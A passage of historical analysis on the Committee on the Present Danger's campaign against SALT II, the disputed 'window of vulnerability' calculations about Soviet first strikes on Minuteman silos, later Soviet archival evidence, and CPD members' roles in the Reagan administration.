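| Launchers for the heaviest ICBMs | No new ones, which left the Soviet Union with 308 and the United States with none |

Each side could also introduce one new type of ICBM. A protocol banned the deployment of mobile ICBMs until the end of 1981. The treaty did not count the Backfire as a strategic bomber, but Brezhnev promised separately to build no more than 30 a year.

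Equal ceilings met the demand Jackson had written into the Senate's approval of SALT I. The Soviet Union would have had to dismantle about 250 launchers and bombers to get down to 2,250, while the United States was already close to that number.

### The objections and the replies

Rostow thought the treaty was wrong to count launchers. "Nobody's ever been killed by a launcher," he said. Limits on launchers encouraged engineers to put as many warheads as possible on each missile, whereas a limit on throw-weight would have encouraged smaller missiles. Under the treaty, the 308 heavy Soviet missiles could carry 3,080 warheads, almost three for every American ICBM. Nitze calculated that a Soviet strike in the early 1980s could destroy about 90 per cent of those ICBMs, and this calculation was the basis of the window of vulnerability.

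In June 1979 Vance asked Nitze whether the limit of ten warheads per heavy missile was at least useful. Nitze said no, because Soviet engineers were unlikely to load more than ten before the treaty expired. Neither man could prove his forecast, but the limit would not have harmed the United States, and it would have prevented a larger threat if Nitze was wrong.

He had a stronger point about equality. The treaty let each side have up to 820 ICBM launchers with multiple warheads. The Soviet Union could reach that ceiling, but the United States could have only 550 because the MX would not be ready before 1985. The administration could answer that the treaty allowed the MX, and that the Soviet Union would have had its missiles with or without an agreement.

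The critics also complained about what the treaty omitted. Rostow wanted it to cover the medium-range Soviet missiles aimed at Europe and Japan, which he believed were meant to separate those countries from Washington. Brzezinski had told Carter in 1977 that the temporary ban on mobile missiles would not delay the MX and would stop a Soviet programme. Nitze replied that Moscow was going ahead with mobile missiles anyway. He was also annoyed about verification, noting privately that officials had "done an Alice in Wonderland on us" by saying that the CIA would only "monitor" Soviet compliance, which avoided asking the agency whether it could verify it.

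A disagreement about American politics lay behind these points. Carter's advisers expected the treaty to make Congress more willing to fund new weapons and to lead to deeper cuts in SALT III, while Nitze expected it to make the public complacent. The events of 1979 fit the advisers' prediction better, at least in the short run. Carter approved full development of the MX in June, and Nunn and other undecided senators made higher defence spending a condition of their support. But some of that pressure came from the CPD's campaign, so these events do not show what would have happened without opposition to the treaty.

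Supporters outside government relied on Warnke's old argument that a lead in missile numbers had no practical use while submarines and bombers could still retaliate. Some of these supporters, including Senator George McGovern, who debated Nitze at Yale in September 1978, still complained that the treaty let both sides build too much.

### Which side had more resources

The CPD was smaller than its opponents in several respects. The Federation of American Scientists had about 7,000 members and was allowed to lobby. The Coalition for a New Foreign and Military Policy, which began in May 1976, claimed to unite more than 40 religious, peace, labour and social action groups, as quoted in the Heritage Foundation's hostile account, *The Anti-Defense Lobby Part 3*. The administration could call on whole departments to make its case. Even with a generous allowance for the difference between 1979 and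 1984, the CPD could not have outspent all of them on a budget of about $300,000.

The CPD's well-funded allies, such as Viguerie's mailing operation, reached far more voters than it did, but the committee had the advantage of its members' standing. In September 1979 Nitze wrote to Senator Frank Church about the result of a Soviet first strike and sent a copy to Senator Jacob Javits. He told Javits that Zumwalt and General Rowny had found his figures consistent with secret American war plans they had studied. Members of Congress were not allowed to see the plans, so they had to decide whom to trust. *The Nitze Scenario* adds that Nitze himself had not seen the latest versions.

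Arms-control advocates had a different kind of access, through their preferred candidate, who had led the negotiations for a year and a half, and through the people running the State Department, who broadly agreed with him. But unlike the CPD, which only had to criticize a compromise with Moscow, they had to defend it.

### Whether the committee manufactured alarm

Rostow said the committee's purpose was to restore "the momentum of American foreign policy", which he thought Vietnam had interrupted. He wanted to persuade Americans that Soviet expansion was the central problem. In the interview published by WGBH, the Boston broadcaster, he denied that this effort had damaged relations with Moscow. He said he disliked harsh rhetoric but that people who address the public should "call things by their right names". Nitze described his own aim to the audience at Yale with the question "How does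 one reduce the likelihood of nuclear war?", and his answer was American strength.

The committee's critics thought these words were euphemisms for frightening people into buying weapons. *The Brooding Hawks*, a newspaper column from the weeks of the Warnke hearings, called the CPD a symbol of a "military-intellectual complex". The committee's name made this suspicion easier to hold, since the 1950 committee of the same name had also publicised a danger that Nitze described and that more spending was supposed to remedy.

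If "manufactured" means that the CPD's leaders did not believe what they said, the evidence is against it. Nitze made the same arguments in private meetings, letters and notes to himself as in his speeches. Some of his opponents also considered part of the problem serious. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, told Brzezinski in 1978 that Nitze's scenarios were "highly implausible" but that the growing vulnerability of Minuteman was "unpleasantly real". Brzezinski and his military assistant spent much of their time on how a president could respond to the attack Nitze described.

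The critics have a better case that the CPD engaged in threat inflation, which means presenting a danger as greater than the available evidence supports and does not require bad faith. The CPD could show that Soviet missiles were becoming more numerous and more accurate. It had much less evidence that Soviet leaders expected to gain from this in a crisis, or that an American president would surrender while he still had his submarines. Rostow's main example was Cuba in 1962, but the United States also had far stronger conventional forces nearby, and Rostow himself said that Kennedy had been preparing a conventional invasion. The crisis therefore cannot show how much of the Soviet retreat was due to the number of nuclear weapons each side had.

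### The treaty in the Senate

Nitze later said that he had never told senators to vote against SALT II and had only wanted them to understand it, but he had spoken against ratification in San Francisco on 20 July 1979. Rostow said both that the committee had asked the Senate to send the treaty back for changes and that it had recommended against ratification. Changes as large as the committee wanted would have required a new negotiation, so the two recommendations would have had nearly the same effect.

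The Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty on 9 November 1979 by 9 votes to 6. The Armed Services Committee had held its own hearings on Warnke without voting, but on 20 December it adopted a report concluding that the treaty as it stood was not in the interest of national security. The vote was 10 to 0, with seven abstentions.

By then other events had damaged the treaty's chances. In late August Church had announced that a Soviet combat brigade was in Cuba, which delayed the Senate's work for weeks, and in November Iranian students had seized the American embassy in Tehran. Both events made the CPD's general picture of American weakness easier to believe, though they had little to do with throw-weight.

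After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan at the end of December, Carter asked the Senate to put SALT II aside. Rostow maintained that the treaty was dead before the invasion. He said the leaders of both parties knew how the votes stood, and that he had tried to warn Vance, who answered that "reasonable men can differ about nose counting in the Senate". The full Senate never voted on the treaty, so neither man's count was tested.

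## The calculation that American missiles could be destroyed in a first strike

Nitze's forecast that a Soviet strike could destroy about 90 per cent of American ICBMs was common in the late 1970s. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, quotes a typical version, in which Moscow would need to fire as few as 210 of its 1,400 ICBMs. With ten warheads each, 210 missiles could send two warheads at each of 1,050 silos, and the United States had 1,054 silos.

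The danger was supposed to begin in the early 1980s, when accurate Soviet missiles arrived, and end in the mid to late 1980s, when the United States fielded better missiles of its own. This interval was the "window of vulnerability". Whether it existed depended on how likely two warheads were to destroy a silo, which depended on how close to the silo they would land.

### One warhead against one silo

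Engineers describe a silo's hardness by the blast pressure it can withstand, in pounds per square inch (psi). One published estimate put Minuteman silos at 2,000 psi, while about 5 psi will wreck most houses. Blast pressure falls with distance, so a warhead destroys a silo only if it explodes within a certain distance, called the lethal radius. This radius is larger for more powerful warheads and smaller for harder silos. Doubling it for a given silo takes eight times the explosive power.

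The usual measure of a missile's accuracy is its circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads land. A smaller CEP means a more accurate missile. If R is the lethal radius, in the same unit as the CEP, the standard formula for one warhead's chance of destroying a silo is:

1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

When R equals the CEP, the chance is 50 per cent, because the CEP is defined as the radius within which half the warheads land. When R is twice the CEP, only one warhead in sixteen lands too far away. The formula assumes that the warheads scatter evenly around the target, with small misses more common than large ones.

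Suppose R is 0.165 nautical miles, or about 1,000 feet. A missile with a CEP of 0.12 nautical miles then has about a 73 per cent chance of destroying the silo, and one with a CEP of 0.25 has about a 26 per cent chance. The two CEPs differ by less than 800 feet, for missiles that fly 8,000 kilometres or more.

The Congressional Budget Office's *Counterforce Issues for the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (1978) gives examples of the same pattern. A one-megaton warhead with a CEP of 1,200 feet had less than a 50 per cent chance of destroying a silo hardened to 2,000 psi. With a CEP of 600 feet, the same warhead had almost a 90 per cent chance. But a 20-kiloton warhead, about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, had less than a 20 per cent chance even at 600 feet. All three results follow from a lethal radius of about 1,080 feet for the one-megaton warhead, scaled down for the smaller one.

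A missile's throw-weight, or payload, determines how many warheads it can carry and how heavy they can be, but not how accurate they are. Friel (2012), a paper written during the SALT II negotiations, put the throw-weight of the main Soviet missiles at 7,000 pounds for one class and 15,000 to 20,000 pounds for another, between three and a half and ten times that of Minuteman. The extra warheads posed little threat to silos while Soviet guidance was poor, but if guidance improved, each one could threaten an additional silo.

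### Two warheads and a thousand silos

Some missiles fail to launch or break down in flight. The Congressional Budget Office assumed that 75 per cent of the newer Soviet missiles would work, which lowers a warhead's chance of destroying a silo from 73 per cent to about 55 per cent. An attacker can compensate by aiming a second warhead at each silo, preferably from a different missile so that one breakdown does not stop both. If each warhead independently has a chance p of destroying the silo, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)².

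The table applies this to 1,000 silos, with the same lethal radius of 0.165 nautical miles.

| CEP (nautical miles) | One warhead that works | One warhead, 75% reliable | Two warheads, 75% reliable | Silos left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 26% | 20% | 35% | about 650 |
| 0.20 | 38% | 28% | 48% | about 520 |
| 0.15 | 57% | 43% | 67% | about 330 |
| 0.12 | 73% | 55% | 80% | about 200 |

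The attacker uses 2,000 warheads in every row, but more than three times as many silos survive in the first row as in the last. American intelligence could count Soviet silos in satellite photographs, but it had to infer the CEP. The outside panel on missile accuracy had admitted in 1976 that nobody could work out the CEP from a missile's design.

American estimates of the CEP of Soviet missiles fell within a few years. In 1974, according to Podvig, the intelligence agencies thought the first Soviet missiles with MIRVs had a CEP of no better than 0.25 nautical miles, and that the next generation might reach 0.15 in the early 1980s. After the outside panels reported, the yearly estimates generally assumed about 0.22 for the first generation, which made little difference by itself. But in October 1977 the Soviet Union began testing improved versions of the same missiles. American analysts apparently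 mistook these for the next generation, arriving early, and estimated their CEP at 0.12 to 0.15. The estimate for 1981 put the chance that two warheads would destroy a Minuteman silo at 75 to 80 per cent, rising to about 90 per cent by the mid-1980s.

### From surviving missiles to political pressure

Nitze had set out the strategic argument in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1976, and the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Civil Preparedness and Limited Nuclear War* (1976) reprints his article. He was more interested in what each side would have left after a Soviet attack than in how many silos the attack would destroy.

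Nitze expected the Soviet Union to have about 15 million pounds of throw-weight under the Vladivostok limits, counting bombers at an equivalent value. That would give it an advantage of at least three to one in missile throw-weight and at least two to one overall. A first strike could widen the gap. Suppose, in round numbers, that the Soviet Union has 12 million pounds of missile throw-weight and the United States has 4 million. If a Soviet attack uses 3 million and destroys 2 million, the Soviet Union has 9 million left and the United States has 2 million, so the ratio rises from 3 to 4.5. Nitze's former assistant T. K. Jones supplied two charts of throw-weight ratios, which according to *The Nitze Scenario* predicted an immense Soviet lead within ten years.

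Nitze then asked what an American president could do after such an attack. He distinguished several levels of deterrence according to what would happen if deterrence failed. With forces designed only to destroy Soviet cities, the United States could make a Soviet victory worthless but could not prevent it. Nitze wanted forces strong enough that a nuclear exchange would end roughly even after a Soviet first strike, so that Moscow would see nothing to gain by striking. He doubted that the United States could regain the ability to win a nuclear war.

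In the scenario that Nitze's biographer named after him, the Soviet Union destroys most American silos while limiting civilian deaths, then demands surrender. The President still has submarines and bombers, but Soviet civilians have left the cities or gone into shelters. If he attacks the cities anyway, the Soviet Union has enough missiles left to destroy American cities, so he may surrender. Nitze thought both governments would foresee this, so he expected Soviet leaders to grow bolder in peacetime.

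Each step needed its own evidence, and Nitze had the least for the last one. He relied on the Cuban missile crisis, supposing that in October 1962 Soviet leaders had asked their generals how a nuclear war would turn out and been told that the United States would win. "One cannot prove that this was the Soviet reasoning," he wrote. He also said that American leaders, himself included, had thought about such a war only in general terms and had put much less weight on nuclear superiority. So by his own account, the side with the advantage had not considered it decisive.

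A ratio of surviving throw-weight also does not measure how much damage the weaker side could still do, and 2 million pounds might be more than enough to ruin the Soviet Union. Some American experts questioned the ratio's relevance, Podvig notes, but the intelligence agencies adopted measures of this kind around 1976 or 1977 and kept them in the estimates until 1981.

As remedies, Nitze suggested limiting the largest Soviet missile, the SS-18, to about 50, and missiles of the SS-17 and SS-19 class to no more than 500 on each side. He calculated that this would cut the Soviet lead in missile throw-weight to one and a half to one. He also proposed moving American missiles among many shelters, so that an attacker would have to hit every shelter to be sure of destroying the missiles.

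### Submarines, dust and fallout

The most common reply was Warnke's earlier argument that submarines and bombers could still retaliate. The Congressional Budget Office found that submarines carried about half the warheads and bombers about half of the force's power to destroy large areas. Only about 30 per cent of the B-52 bombers were on alert in normal times, but more would be ready in a crisis. Their crews needed three to six minutes to take off, and missiles from Soviet submarines would take ten to fifteen minutes to arrive. The yearly estimate for 1980, which Podvig quotes, concluded that submarines and bombers could destroy more than 70 per cent of "Soviet economic value" without the ICBMs.

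Nitze argued that a president could not use the missile submarines without inviting the destruction of American cities, because their missiles could not destroy Soviet silos. James Schlesinger, defence secretary from 1973 to 1975, also considered the main submarine missile, Poseidon, useless against silos, according to a U.S. Department of Defense history. By the formula, a 40-kiloton Poseidon warhead with a CEP of 1,500 feet had about a 4 per cent chance of destroying a silo hardened to 2,000 psi.

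But a president would have had more choices than destroying cities or surrendering. The Congressional Budget Office pointed out that the surviving forces could attack Soviet armies or isolated economic targets. It also doubted that the United States would still want a controlled response after an attack that had killed millions of Americans.

The first explosion might also destroy the table's second warhead, a problem analysts called fratricide. Debris, heat and dust could wreck an arriving warhead, and most analysts thought no more than two could explode near one silo. Even two would be difficult, because the first would have to go off several hundred feet up to avoid throwing up debris, and the second would need split-second timing. Exploding at that height would also make the first warhead less accurate and less destructive. A safer plan was to set both warheads to explode on the ground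 and rely on the second only if the first failed.

The Congressional Budget Office calculated that Soviet missiles with a CEP of 1,200 feet would destroy 54 per cent of American ICBMs under the safer plan. Two successful explosions at each silo would raise that share by 8 percentage points, but a failed attempt at two would lower it by 10. The office estimated that the safer plan would destroy only about 40 per cent if the CEP was 1,500 feet, and more than 90 per cent if a later generation of missiles achieved 600 feet.

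These were best guesses, and Soviet planners would have had to consider how wrong they might be. Treaties barred both sides from testing silos with nuclear explosions in the atmosphere. The United States tested its missiles over the Pacific but would have fired them over the Arctic, where small differences in gravity might send them off target, and the Soviet Union presumably faced a similar problem. Allowing for these uncertainties, the Congressional Budget Office thought that between 30 and 60 per cent of American ICBMs would survive an attack by missiles with a CEP of 1,200 feet. Leitenberg (2026), who surveyed more than 40 models of such exchanges, adds that anything limiting an American strike on silos would limit a Soviet one in the same way.

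Herman Kahn, the director of the Hudson Institute and a well-known writer on nuclear war, gave the opposite warning at the Joint Committee on Defense Production's hearing in April 1976. Nobody had ever used these weapons in a war, so their performance was uncertain. This should make an attacker cautious, but it also means that retaliation might fail as easily as a first strike. Kahn said that in the previous decade or two scientists had discovered effects of nuclear explosions that could have stopped most of the retaliatory forces deployed at the time.

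The physicist Richard Garwin thought cheap obstacles could make the attack still harder. In an article printed with the hearing, he proposed surrounding each silo with thousands of thin steel rods. A warhead arriving at several times the speed of sound would probably break up on a rod before its fuse could set it off. The steel for each silo would cost about $60,000. He also designed a device that would throw a curtain of pebbles into the warhead's path, though the ABM Treaty seemed to forbid it. Garwin conceded that an attacker could clear the rods with earlier explosions, but this would take more warheads and better timing. He was surprised that the Defense Department, which had worried about Minuteman since 1969, showed little interest.

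The United States could also have launched its ICBMs in the half-hour before the Soviet warheads arrived. If the Soviets waited an hour or more for the dust to clear before sending further warheads, the United States would have had even more time to launch the missiles that survived. Relying on this option, known as launch under attack, was dangerous, because a president would have had only minutes to decide and a false alarm could have started a war. But even if Washington had not adopted it as policy, Moscow could never count on hitting full silos.

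Finally, an attack on silos would have killed many civilians. In 1974 Schlesinger told the Senate that an attack with a single one-megaton weapon on each silo might kill about 800,000 people. Garwin noted that later estimates, based on an attack large enough to be militarily effective, ranged from 3.5 to 22 million. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, gives a similar range, 2 to 20 million, for people without adequate shelter from the fallout. Soviet leaders could hardly have expected a president to treat an attack that killed so many people as a limited step in bargaining.

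### What the Soviet missiles could do

Podvig tested the forecast itself using the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry to the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee from 1974 to 1990. The papers, now at the Hoover Institution, include copies of official documents and notes Kataev took at the time.

| | American estimates | Soviet records |
|---|---|---|
| CEP of the first missiles with MIRVs | 470 metres, later about 400 | 650–700 metres |
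| CEP of the improved versions, in service from 1979 | 220–280 metres | 350–430 metres |
| Hardness of Soviet silos | 5,000 psi, or even 15,000–25,000 | 1,500 psi at most |
| Soviet ICBMs that would survive an American first strike, late 1970s | about 650 | about 300 |

The 1974 estimate had already overstated the accuracy of the first-generation Soviet missiles, and the later revision increased the error. For the improved versions, the error was large enough to change the result of the calculation. In the worked example, an attack with two warheads per silo leaves about 560 of 1,000 silos standing if the CEP is 400 metres (about 0.22 nautical miles), compared with about 200 if it is 0.12 nautical miles. The Soviet Union later built missiles with a CEP of 220 metres (about 0.12 nautical miles), but it decided to develop them only in 1983 and did not deploy them until the late 1980s.

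Much of the advantage that Nitze calculated the Soviet Union would have left did not exist, because many Soviet silos were not hard enough. In 1979 only 24 per cent of them could withstand 1,500 psi, and 41 per cent could withstand no more than 150 psi. Nitze's critics had mostly argued instead that the surviving advantage would be useless. In 1978 American intelligence projected that about 670 Soviet ICBMs, but only about 17 of 1,000 American ones, would survive a first strike in 1988.

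Podvig calculated how much of the Minuteman force Soviet missiles could have destroyed each year, given the Soviet force's recorded accuracy, explosive power and size. He found that by 1991 the force had barely reached the capability that American intelligence had reported a decade earlier. He concluded that the window of vulnerability "did not exist". His conclusion is right for the early 1980s, the period the forecast was about. He also wrote that Soviet ICBMs were never capable of destroying most of the Minuteman force, which is hard to reconcile with his own result for 1991.

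The evidence has several limits. Most of the technical figures come from a single document in Kataev's papers. Soviet planners recorded the maximum error of their missiles, so Podvig divided by 2.3 to get the CEP. The test flights covered about 6,300 kilometres, compared with 8,000 to 9,000 for a real attack, and he lacked the details to correct for the difference. Since errors usually grow with distance, the correction would probably make the missiles look less accurate. The high American figures for hardness are also indirect, because later researchers inferred them from a NATO list of targets.

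His model is simple, assuming 85 per cent reliability and no fratricide, and he notes that simple models tend to understate what an attacker could do. But when he gave it the American assumptions about accuracy and explosive power, it produced the American results, so his different conclusion comes from the data. He also cites some independent support from American analysts, who in 1985 raised their estimate of the CEP of the SS-19, one of the improved missiles, from 0.12 to 0.21 nautical miles (about 390 metres), which is close to the Soviet figure.

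A cautious government might reasonably have planned for better Soviet missiles than it expected, and the analysts of the 1970s did not have Kataev's papers. But the Congressional Budget Office estimated the missiles' accuracy nearly correctly in January 1978 using only public sources. It assumed a CEP of 1,200 to 1,500 feet (about 370 to 460 metres) for the missiles the Soviet Union was then deploying, and treated 600 feet as a possibility for a later generation. Its main error was in explosive power. It assumed that each SS-18 warhead had a yield of 1.5 megatons, but the improved version carried ten warheads of half a megaton each, so even the office's moderate forecast of the damage was probably too high.

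### The Scowcroft Commission

In January 1983 Reagan appointed a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired Air Force general who had been Ford's national security adviser, to decide what to do with the MX missile. Planners had spent years on schemes for moving the MX around so that the Soviet Union could not target it. The commission reported, in Podvig's summary, that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible, and it recommended putting the MX in existing Minuteman silos. Podvig thinks this settled the question of the window of vulnerability.

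The commission reached this conclusion without the Soviet records. It accepted the arms controllers' old reply to Nitze that a disarming attack would have to destroy the submarines and bombers as well as the ICBMs, so its finding did not depend on whether Soviet warheads could hit silos.

The commission's recommendation was harder to defend by the critics' own reasoning, since it put the MX, a new missile with ten warheads, in silos they had described as almost certain to be destroyed. The Congressional Budget Office had warned against this in 1978. It thought an MX in a vulnerable silo would be of little use for retaliation as Soviet accuracy improved, and would give Moscow a strong reason to strike first in a crisis. The commission also recommended developing a small single-warhead ICBM, the kind Nitze had favoured in his 1977 testimony.

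## From opposition to office, 1979 to 1988

On 3 January 1980, a week after Soviet troops took Kabul, Carter asked the Senate's majority leader to delay the debate and vote on SALT II. The treaty stayed with the Senate, though writers often say Carter withdrew it. In November he lost the presidency to Ronald Reagan, who had joined the CPD in 1979. By the end of 1981 several of the treaty's best-known opponents had posts in the new administration, including one who ran the arms-control agency.

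### How many members took office

Reagan took no active part in the CPD, but the committee was proud of how many of its members he appointed, according to *Register of the Committee on the Present Danger records* (Vaisse 2002), a guide to the group's papers. Published counts of these appointees differ. Militarist Monitor names 33 people with posts in his first administration, more than twenty of them in national security. Powerbase gives 32. The Institute for China-America Studies writes of "as many as 30" high-level national security officials, and the Washington Free Beacon's *National Security Group Reestablished With Focus on China Threat* puts all 33 in national security positions. Some accounts count Reagan in addition to the 33, although he is the first name on the list.

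Most of the disagreement disappears once the 33 names are sorted by the kind of post they held.

| Kind of post | Members |
|---|---|
| President | 1 |
| Foreign policy, defence and intelligence posts | 18 |
| Other posts (domestic policy, synthetic fuels, a UN human rights commission) | 3 |
| Part-time advisory boards only | 11 |

About 18 appointees therefore worked mainly on foreign policy or defence. They included William Casey at the CIA, Richard Allen as national security adviser, and Iklé and Perle at the Defense Department. The higher figure of 46, also from Common Dreams (2004), is the number of members who advised Reagan's transition team.

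The part-time seats also had some value. Eight members on the list joined PFIAB, which Carter had abolished and Reagan revived. In October 1981 Reagan announced 19 appointments to it, according to The American Presidency Project's *Appointment of 19 Members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board* (1981). The vice-chairman was Leo Cherne, who had settled the rules for Team B with Bush.

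None of these counts shows that membership got anyone a job. Casey had run Reagan's campaign and Allen had advised him on foreign policy, so both would probably have joined the administration anyway. Membership was also a poor predictor of what people did in office. The list includes both George Shultz, the secretary of state from 1982, and Perle, who fought many of Shultz's arms-control proposals. It does not include Caspar Weinberger, who directed the build-up as defence secretary.

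Still, the contrast with 1977 is large. The Institute for China-America Studies reports that Carter chose none of the 53 people the CPD suggested. The Coalition for a Democratic Majority similarly complained that it got 3 posts out of 50. The two groups shared several leaders, so both accounts may come from the same list.

### Rostow, Pipes and Nitze in government

Rostow became director of ACDA in 1981 and turned out to be more interested in an agreement than some of his colleagues were. He defended a compromise that Nitze had worked out with a Soviet negotiator. Conservative Republican senators blocked his choice of deputy, and in January 1983 Reagan dismissed him and replaced him with Kenneth Adelman, another CPD member.

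Pipes spent 1981 and 1982 on the staff of the National Security Council as its specialist on the Soviet Union. In March 1981 he told a reporter that Soviet leaders would have to choose between changing their system peacefully and going to war, and the administration quickly disowned the remark. He had more success with a directive on which he did much of the early work. Reagan signed it in January 1983, shortly after Pipes had gone back to Harvard. It made change inside the Soviet Union an aim of American policy, but it also called for negotiations. Militarist Monitor says Pipes opposed an agreement at the Reykjavik summit while on the council staff, which must be a mistake, because the summit was in October 1986.

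Nitze lasted longest. He led the talks on medium-range missiles from 1981 to 1983, and late in 1984 he became Shultz's chief adviser on arms control. According to *The Strategic Concept*, another chapter of Nitze's biography, Shultz wanted decisions to pass from Nitze to himself to Reagan, whatever the committees of officials recommended. Nitze did not report to Adelman, whose agency, ACDA, was supposed to lead on arms control. ACDA remained marginal, as it had been when Kissinger ran SALT I, but now a founder of the CPD was bypassing it.

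### What had changed before Reagan took office

Public opinion on defence spending had been shifting since the end of the Vietnam War. According to Gallup, a majority thought during the war that the government spent too much, but these views had moderated by 1976. *Changes in Public Support for U.S. Military Spending* (Kriesberg and Klein, 1980) reports that the share who thought it spent too little rose from 12 per cent in 1973 to 30 per cent in 1978. The CPD went public in November 1976, so it cannot have started this trend.

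NORC, the research organisation that runs the General Social Survey, found that support for more defence spending doubled between 1978 and 1980. It finished its 1980 interviews that spring, months before the election. NORC therefore dates the shift before Reagan's victory, whereas Gallup dates it afterwards. NORC's dating is more useful here because it had asked the question repeatedly in the years before the election.

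Carter had also changed his position. He had campaigned in 1976 on cutting the defence budget, but in December 1979 he announced that he would ask for an increase of about 5 per cent above inflation. In 1980 he and Reagan both campaigned for higher spending.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1976 | The CPD publishes its first statement |
| June 1979 | Carter approves the MX missile and signs SALT II |
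| 4 November 1979 | Iranian students seize the American embassy in Tehran |
| 12 December 1979 | Carter announces the increase in defence spending |
| 20 December 1979 | The Senate Armed Services Committee adopts its report against SALT II |
| Late December 1979 | Soviet troops enter Afghanistan |
| 3 January 1980 | Carter asks the Senate to defer SALT II |
| November 1980 | Reagan wins the election, and Republicans win the Senate |

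The Heritage Foundation's *What Price Defense?* calculated that, after cuts by Congress, Reagan's defence spending for 1982 to 1986 would exceed Carter's requests by only $116 billion, or about $23 billion a year. Heritage was arguing against further cuts and had a reason to make the increase look small. Carter also sent his last budget to Congress in January 1981, when he was about to leave office and would not have to find the money. Even so, the calculation is hard to reconcile with the idea that the military build-up began with Reagan.

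### What caused the turn against détente

The CPD's influence is clearest in the Senate. Vaisse reports that drafts in the CPD's files show it was "intimately involved" in preparing the Armed Services Committee's report on SALT II, and that it tracked each senator's position. The Institute for China-America Studies goes further, crediting the CPD with gradually winning the debate in Congress, in the press and among the public. There is less evidence that it swayed the public. Tyroler claimed a mailing list of 14,000, including 900 journalists. That is a good way to reach people who write about defence, but it cannot by itself explain a doubling in a national survey.

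Team B's influence inside the government is harder to trace. Carter's officials read the gloomier estimates that followed the exercise and still negotiated SALT II. In July 1980 Carter signed a directive that gave more weight to Soviet military and political targets in American war plans. The directive developed a policy that Schlesinger had announced in 1974, two years before Team B met, even though it looks like a concession to Team B's view of nuclear war.

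Soviet behaviour provides a simpler explanation. The Soviet Union deployed more accurate missiles, sent Cuban troops and its own weapons to Africa, placed a new missile, the SS-20, within range of Western Europe, and invaded Afghanistan. Any American government would have had to respond. But *Cold war belligerence and U.S. public opinion toward defense spending* (2003), a statistical study, found that public opinion on defence spending reacted to changes in American belligerence and not to changes in Soviet belligerence. That favours explanations in which American leaders and campaigners interpreted events for the public. American leaders were themselves reacting to Moscow, however, so Soviet actions could have affected opinion through them.

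The hostage crisis and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan fit the timing of the jump best. For more than a year, the hostage crisis reminded Americans nightly of the weakness the CPD had warned about. The invasion made it politically impossible to ask senators to approve a treaty with Moscow, so Carter gave up in January 1980, though he might not have found 67 votes anyway. The invasion cannot explain the budget increase he had announced two weeks before it.

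Party politics explains the change in personnel more directly than any argument about missiles. A Republican president replaces a Democratic president's officials, and many people voted for Reagan because of inflation and unemployment. The CPD helped determine who was available to replace them. Some of the replacements were Democrats whom Carter had disappointed, and members of the Coalition for a Democratic Majority helped Reagan win, according to Militarist Monitor's *Coalition for a Democratic Majority*.

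Defence companies had an interest in higher spending, and critics often point to the CPD's business members. Militarist Monitor lists 13 business figures on the founding board. Most were bankers, publishers, consultants or heads of other civilian firms, and none ran one of the big missile or aircraft manufacturers. Three allied conservative groups, to which CPD members also belonged, spent almost $4 million against SALT II, many times the CPD's annual budget. Commercial interest may help to explain where such money came from, but it explains less well why opinion changed when it did, since the companies had wanted contracts in 1973 as much as in 1980.

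Public opinion then affected the budget. Bartels (1991), in *Constituency Opinion and Congressional Policy Making*, compared House members' votes on defence in 1981 with what their constituents had wanted during the 1980 campaign. He estimated that public demand added almost $17 billion, about 10 per cent, to the Pentagon's appropriation for 1982. His estimate does not show who or what had created that demand.

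No available survey can separate the CPD's effect on public opinion from the effect of events. The General Social Survey tables in Smith (1998) skip from 1978 to 1980, and the Senate's SALT II hearings, the row over the Soviet brigade in Cuba, the embassy seizure in Tehran and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan all fell between those two surveys. Even monthly polls would have left a problem. The invasion made the CPD's warnings more believable, but people heard about it from politicians and commentators who had been listening to the CPD for three years, so the warnings also affected what people thought the invasion meant.

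The slow rise before 1978 probably owed more to the end of the Vietnam War and to Soviet conduct than to the CPD. The events of late 1979 probably explain most of the speed of the change that followed. The committee's most likely contributions were to harden Senate opposition and to have experienced people ready with an agreed programme when Reagan won.

### Where the arms controllers went

The arms-control community lost its government posts in 1981, but it quickly regained its public authority, and the new administration kept more of the community's policy than the CPD had wanted.

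By 1982 support for more defence spending had fallen by half, which NORC called by far the largest shift on any question in its survey's 14-year history. Support reached a low of 15 per cent in 1985. The CPD no longer had growing public support, though the fall does not prove that people had rejected Reagan's view of the Soviet Union. Some may have thought that he had already spent enough.

Many people were now frightened of nuclear war itself. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher who had studied at MIT, proposed that both superpowers stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Her proposal became the nuclear freeze campaign, which brought between half a million and a million people to a rally in New York in June 1982. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes that August. It passed a version in May 1983, by 278 to 149, but the Senate never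 agreed to it.

The freeze campaign gave arms-control experts an audience, but many of them thought a freeze too crude because it would have blocked safer weapons as well as more dangerous ones and would have been difficult to verify. A few scientists had advised presidents in private in the 1960s, but experts now had to work alongside churches, town meetings and local campaigners who had their own ideas about what to ask for.

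Congress gave arms-control supporters other ways to influence policy. When Reagan nominated Adelman to head ACDA, they attacked his record much as the CPD had attacked Warnke's, and the Senate confirmed him by only 57 to 42. Congress also funded only 50 of the 100 MX missiles the administration wanted, even though the Scowcroft Commission had endorsed the missile.

The community was also based in universities and scientific societies, where missile defence became the most important subject. In March 1983 Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for defences that might make nuclear missiles useless. Bethe and Garwin, who had opposed Safeguard, published technical criticisms of it. McNamara, McGeorge Bundy and George Kennan, the diplomat who had devised the policy of containing the Soviet Union, argued that SDI would destabilise the nuclear balance.

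*The Strategic Concept* is too harsh on these critics when it concludes that their advice became irrelevant because Soviet negotiators returned to the talks in 1985 despite SDI. In February 1985 Nitze publicly said that defences should be deployed only if they worked, could survive an attack, and cost less to expand than the extra missiles needed to overwhelm them. Arms controllers had made similar objections to missile defence since the 1960s. Daniel Graham, a former colleague of Nitze's on Team B who now led a group lobbying for missile defence, complained that Nitze had written the conditions "to kill" SDI. General William Burns, who had served on Nitze's negotiating team, replied that they were meant only to prevent a premature deployment.

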